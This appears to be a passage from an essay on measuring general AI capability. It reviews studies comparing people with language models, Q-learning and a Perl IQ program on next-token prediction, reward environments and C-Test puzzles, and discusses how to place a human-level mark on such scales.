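To test whether general capability is one quantity, researchers could take 20 or 30 models released within a few months of each other, trained on data as different as possible, and have people grade them on kinds of work that no benchmark in the index covers. If the index correlated with the grades at 0.9, it would put about 86% of pairs of models in the same order as the grades. That would be strong evidence that one quantity explains most of what matters, and that shared training data and release dates aren't the only reasons for the correlation. At a correlation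 of 0.3, it would order about 60% of pairs correctly, only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel would have the better case. This would be a better test than comparing one pair of models, which can't decide the question, or running another factor analysis on a mix of old and new models, since both sides would expect that to find a large general factor.

The graders would need to mark two separate sets of tasks for each kind of work. If a model's marks on one set poorly predicted its marks on the other, a low correlation with the index might only reflect noisy grading.

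Testing Goldfeder and colleagues' claim requires a different experiment, because abilities could correlate strongly across models even if specialists were always better. Developers could train two models with the same amount of computing, one on a single kind of work and the other on many kinds, and compare them on the specialist's task. They could then repeat the comparison for other kinds of work. If the specialists clearly won in most cases, that would support the case for specialization. If a broadly trained model won, its training on other work must have helped, as one would expect if much of its capability is general.

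## Where people fall on scales built without them

Even if one number described general capability, we couldn't use it to tell which systems are at human level without measuring people on the same scale. Researchers have tried this with text prediction, small artificial worlds, and letter puzzles whose difficulty comes from a formula. Each time, people did no better than a system that few people would call generally intelligent.

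### Guessing the next token

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token in passages from web pages, showing them the right token after each guess. The participants were staff and advisers of the researchers' lab or members of a Facebook group. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time, compared with 56% for GPT-3, released in 2020. GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, was more accurate than every participant.

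Practice made little difference, since the seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each still scored between 26% and 32%. Part of the gap may come from tokens that are odd fragments of words. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably. But that filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do, so the fragments don't explain all of the narrowing.

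Accuracy depends only on a player's first choice, whereas perplexity depends on the probability they give to the right token. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so a second experiment asked people to compare two tokens at a time. Let $h(x)$ be the probability that a person gives to token $x$, and let $y$ be the token that actually came next. Since the probabilities add up to 1,

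$$h(y)=\frac{1}{\sum_x h(x)/h(y)}$$

Suppose the right token is "tea" and only two others are possible. Someone who thinks "coffee" is half as likely as "tea" and "soup" a quarter as likely gives "tea" a probability of 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%. With 50,000 possible tokens, the researchers estimated the sum in the denominator from a few alternatives that the language model GPT-2 small suggested.

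On this estimate, the 54 participants predicted text worse than GPT-2 small, which has 117 million parameters. The second experiment is the weaker of the two because some players found the scoring hard to understand and nobody could express more than 99% confidence. People may therefore have lost points for being bad with probabilities rather than with language. The guessing game doesn't have this problem and gave the same result. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite an experiment by Goldstein and others in which 50 people's combined guesses about a podcast transcript were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

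A widely quoted figure had put people well ahead, with a perplexity of about 12 compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. It came from a study in which people rated how human sentences seemed but did not predict text themselves. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of weak language models and extended it to the ratings of human text. A human-level mark based on that figure would have been above GPT-3's performance instead of below GPT-2's.

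Writing and predicting are different skills, which helps explain the result. Someone continuing "She ordered a" needs only one sensible next word, while a predictor has to judge how likely "coffee", "taxi" and "new" each are. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that models may have outscored people partly by storing more general knowledge, and that a system can predict the next token well and still plan badly.

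A human-level mark is therefore of little use on Pachocki's proposed scale. His graph of log-perplexity starts with GPT-3.5. If people predict code about as badly as they predict web pages, every model on the graph predicts better than people do. Programmers might do better on code than the players did on web pages, but nobody has published a comparison on OpenAI's private data.

### Good, Evil and a table of rewards

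In *Comparing humans and AI agents* (2011), Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues gave people and a program the same small test, based on the idea behind universal intelligence. Each environment has three to nine cells, with actions that lead from one cell to another. Two characters, Good and Evil, each repeat a randomly generated sequence of moves. Good leaves positive rewards in the cells it visits and Evil leaves negative ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. The player sees every cell but has to work out which character is which. Random play earns zero on average, and no mistake can trap a player in a hopeless position.

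The players were 20 PhD students, researchers and teachers from a university department. Each completed seven exercises with a total of 350 moves, which the experimenters expected to take about 20 minutes. The program was Q-learning, which keeps a table of expected rewards and is the method behind three of the agents in the AIQ test. The experimenters had chosen its two main settings by trying 400 combinations on random environments, which gave it some help.

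Q-learning averaged 0.259 and people averaged 0.237. The difference was far from significant ($p=0.506$), and the two did about equally well at every size of environment. With only 20 people tested, people could still have a modest lead. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval from people being about 0.09 behind to about 0.05 ahead, which rules out the large lead one might have expected them to have over a program that only fills in a table.

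Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't regard Q-learning as very intelligent, so they concluded that the test wasn't general enough. They doubt that the cells and characters put people at a disadvantage. They mainly suspect that the problem is how the test chooses environments. Simple patterns come up most often, and even complicated environments allow no rich interaction, because Good and Evil never react to the player. They would give more weight to environments in which players can build on earlier knowledge and interact with one another. Longer exercises might not help people, since Q-learning needs many repetitions to learn and some players already found the hardest patterns very difficult.

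### Letter puzzles and a 960-line program

The letter sequences in José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test look much like part of an IQ test. The next letter in "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" is g, because the sequence alternates between two others. One goes backwards through the alphabet from a, wrapping round to z (a, z, y, x), and the other goes forwards two letters at a time (a, c, e, g).

In most IQ tests, as *On the universality of cognitive tests* (2013) points out, a question's difficulty comes from how a population of people did on it. The C-Test calculates difficulty with a version of Kolmogorov complexity that Leonid Levin devised, which adds a charge for running time:

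$$Kt(x)=\min_{p}\big[\ell(p)+\log_2 \text{time}(p)\big]$$

Here $p$ is any program that prints the sequence $x$, and $\ell(p)$ is its length. A program of 10 bits that takes 1,024 steps counts as 20, while one of 14 bits that takes 16 steps counts as 18. Counting time also lets a search finish even though some programs never stop. Once the search has found a program that counts as 18, it can drop any other that has run for more than $2^{18}$ steps.

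*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) explains that the C-Test keeps a sequence only if no rival pattern is about as simple as the simplest one, so that each sequence has one clearly best answer. The designers set the difficulty range themselves, from 7 to 14, because they found easier puzzles trivial and harder ones really challenging.

People who did well on the C-Test also tended to do well on IQ tests. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, call the correlation strong but give no coefficient. They describe the experiment as amateur and admit that many difficult tasks would correlate with IQ. Even so, the result seemed to link a mathematical definition of difficulty to what psychologists measure, and the next step was to give the test to machines.

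*A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a student project of about 960 lines of Perl code, written in part of a semester. The program looks for keywords to identify the type of question. For a number series, it checks a short list of patterns, such as adding a constant, multiplying by a constant, or adding the two previous terms. To find letters that complete several words, it searches a word list. It can't do picture questions, number grids or several other common types, so the researchers gave it the marks that guessing would earn on average, such as a quarter of a mark for a question with four options.

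| IQ test | Program's score |
|---|---|
| Eight tests from a book by the psychologist Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5, average 105.5 |
| A.C.E. | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| A test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |

The program averaged 96 over all twelve tests, close to the human average of 100. A person had to reformat most of the questions first, so the program didn't do all the work of understanding them. It also did badly on tests that relied on language and general knowledge. But Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that it scored slightly higher than people on the C-Test, whose puzzles are all of a kind it handles well.

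A later program suggests that such questions are less neutral than they look. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* describes a system that searches only for patterns simple enough for a model of the human mind with limited resources. It solved 28 of the 38 number series on a standard IQ test, more than the average person does. The mathematical packages Maple and Mathematica each solved 9, and WolframAlpha solved 12. Those packages can do far more mathematics than this system, so much of the skill in these puzzles may be knowing which patterns a person would consider.

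The correlation with IQ is compatible with the Perl program's score because skill at continuing sequences, like skill at repeating digits from memory, is a sign of wider ability in people but not in a program built for it. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo also give the reverse case of reading distorted letters to prove that one isn't a robot. This takes people almost no thought and probably has little to do with differences in human intelligence, but the computers of the time couldn't do it.

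### Is the scale wrong, or the idea of intelligence?

When a scale ranks people close to a trivial program, one can conclude either that the scale leaves out most of what we mean by general intelligence or that our idea of general intelligence is centred on people.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues draw the first conclusion, and a good argument supports it. A definition should stay reasonably close to the concept it defines. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) includes this among four criteria for judging definitions, even though it criticises existing definitions as too centred on people. A person can learn to cook, settle a quarrel or write a Perl program, but Q-learning could not learn to do any of these, however much it practised. A scale that rates the two as equal must be measuring something much narrower than intelligence.

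If researchers reject every scale on which people don't come out ahead, their reasoning is circular, because they have built the human ranking into a test that was meant to be independent of people. Their reason for rejecting a scale must not depend on people at all. One check would be to run the test on several AI systems whose breadth is known to differ greatly. If a system that can do thousands of tasks scores no higher than Q-learning, the test is too narrow, regardless of how people score on it.

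Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *C-tests revisited*, gives another such reason. In a sequence puzzle, the rule that generates the sequence is also the solution, so a complex puzzle needs a complex solution. In an interactive environment the two can differ, since a very complex environment may still be easy. He therefore proposes to define the difficulty of an environment $\mu$ as the length of the simplest policy that does acceptably well in it:

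$$\hbar(\mu)=\min\{L(\pi):\ \mathbb{E}[R(\pi,\mu)]\ge 1-\epsilon\}$$

$L(\pi)$ is the length of the policy $\pi$, $R$ is its score, and $\epsilon$ is how far below a perfect score it may fall. Under this definition, short, trivial programs can't succeed at difficult tasks. An 80-bit program, for example, can't succeed at a task with a difficulty above 80, because its success would show that the difficulty was 80 or less.

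That ceiling doesn't help with the Perl program, which is much longer than the rules behind the C-Test's puzzles. Making the puzzles harder wouldn't help, since people would start failing long before the program's length became the limit. People probably have the advantage in tasks whose shortest solution contains a great deal of knowledge, such as holding a conversation. But they would do very badly at nearly all of the countless tasks with long solutions. Somebody would have to search for the ones people can do, which means people would be choosing the tasks again.

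This is the best argument for the second conclusion, and it fits Goldfeder and colleagues' view that people are specialists. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues don't necessarily expect people to do well on tests like SuperARC, though they argue that people could solve them in principle. The text result is also hard to attribute to unfamiliar material, because people wrote the web pages.

The Perl program has average human ability at some kinds of puzzle, but it doesn't follow that it has average human intelligence, and "general intelligence" is a poor name for that ability. The first conclusion is therefore more convincing for the C-Test and the Good and Evil test, whose narrowness we can describe without mentioning people. For text prediction, both conclusions are partly right, because the models are better than people at the task, but the task covers only part of what people mean by intelligence.

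### Whether the test suits its players

A defender of human ability can also object that these tests took an unnatural form for people, who had to think in tokens, put numbers on their confidence, and learn from coloured arrows. On ARC-AGI-3, whose games involve objects and space, people did far better than every model tested when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Most people would probably do very badly if the same games were presented as long lists of numbers.

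This shows that the human-level mark can move a long way without any change in the underlying task, but not which form of the task is fair. A picture lets people use a visual system that has had a lifetime of practice, which makes the test fairer but also helps them. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues tried to avoid bias in either direction. They gave Evil a neutral symbol instead of a skull and crossbones so that players got no hints, but made rewards easy to recognise so that players didn't waste effort decoding the screen.

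No interface will be neutral for every kind of test-taker, but testers can measure how much the interface affects scores. They could give one group of people the pictures and another the numbers, do the same with the AI systems, and publish all four results. The whole-word analysis by Shlegeris and colleagues was a small step toward this.

### What it takes to mark a scale

To place a human-level mark, testers need to sample people and report who they were, how they were recruited, how much they practised and what they saw. The samples so far are small and unrepresentative. Staff at an AI lab probably know more about predicting tokens than most people do, and a university department doesn't represent the general population. In both cases, a representative sample would probably put the mark lower.

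The human mark on a scale should also show how much people differ, but the Good and Evil test was too short to measure this well. People's scores had a standard deviation of 0.150. Q-learning's scores had a standard deviation of 0.122, even though it was the same program every time, so they varied only by chance, including which environments it was given. If chance affected people equally, it accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in their scores ($0.122^2/0.150^2=0.66$). Longer tests, or the same environments for everyone, would give a much better idea of how far people differ.

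None of these experiments needed experts to take the test or grade the answers, because the original text, the reward program or the formula determined every score. This makes it cheap to find the human level on these scales. Participants in the second text experiment received $15 for a full set of questions, so all 54 cost at most $810, whereas METR may need several weeks of a specialist's time to measure one long task.

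Testers can also anchor a scale to machines. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) revives the C-Test with language models as the reference. This avoids recruiting people, but it brings back the problem of an unstable reference population. In 2012, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo raised the further objection that an average machine means little, because a programmer can build a machine with almost any pattern of abilities.

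Testers need experts only if the mark is supposed to represent experts. On OpenAI's code, a sample of ordinary adults would produce a valid but uninformative mark, since most of them can't read code. Testers could add a second mark for working programmers and a third for the engineers who wrote the code without changing any model's place on the scale.
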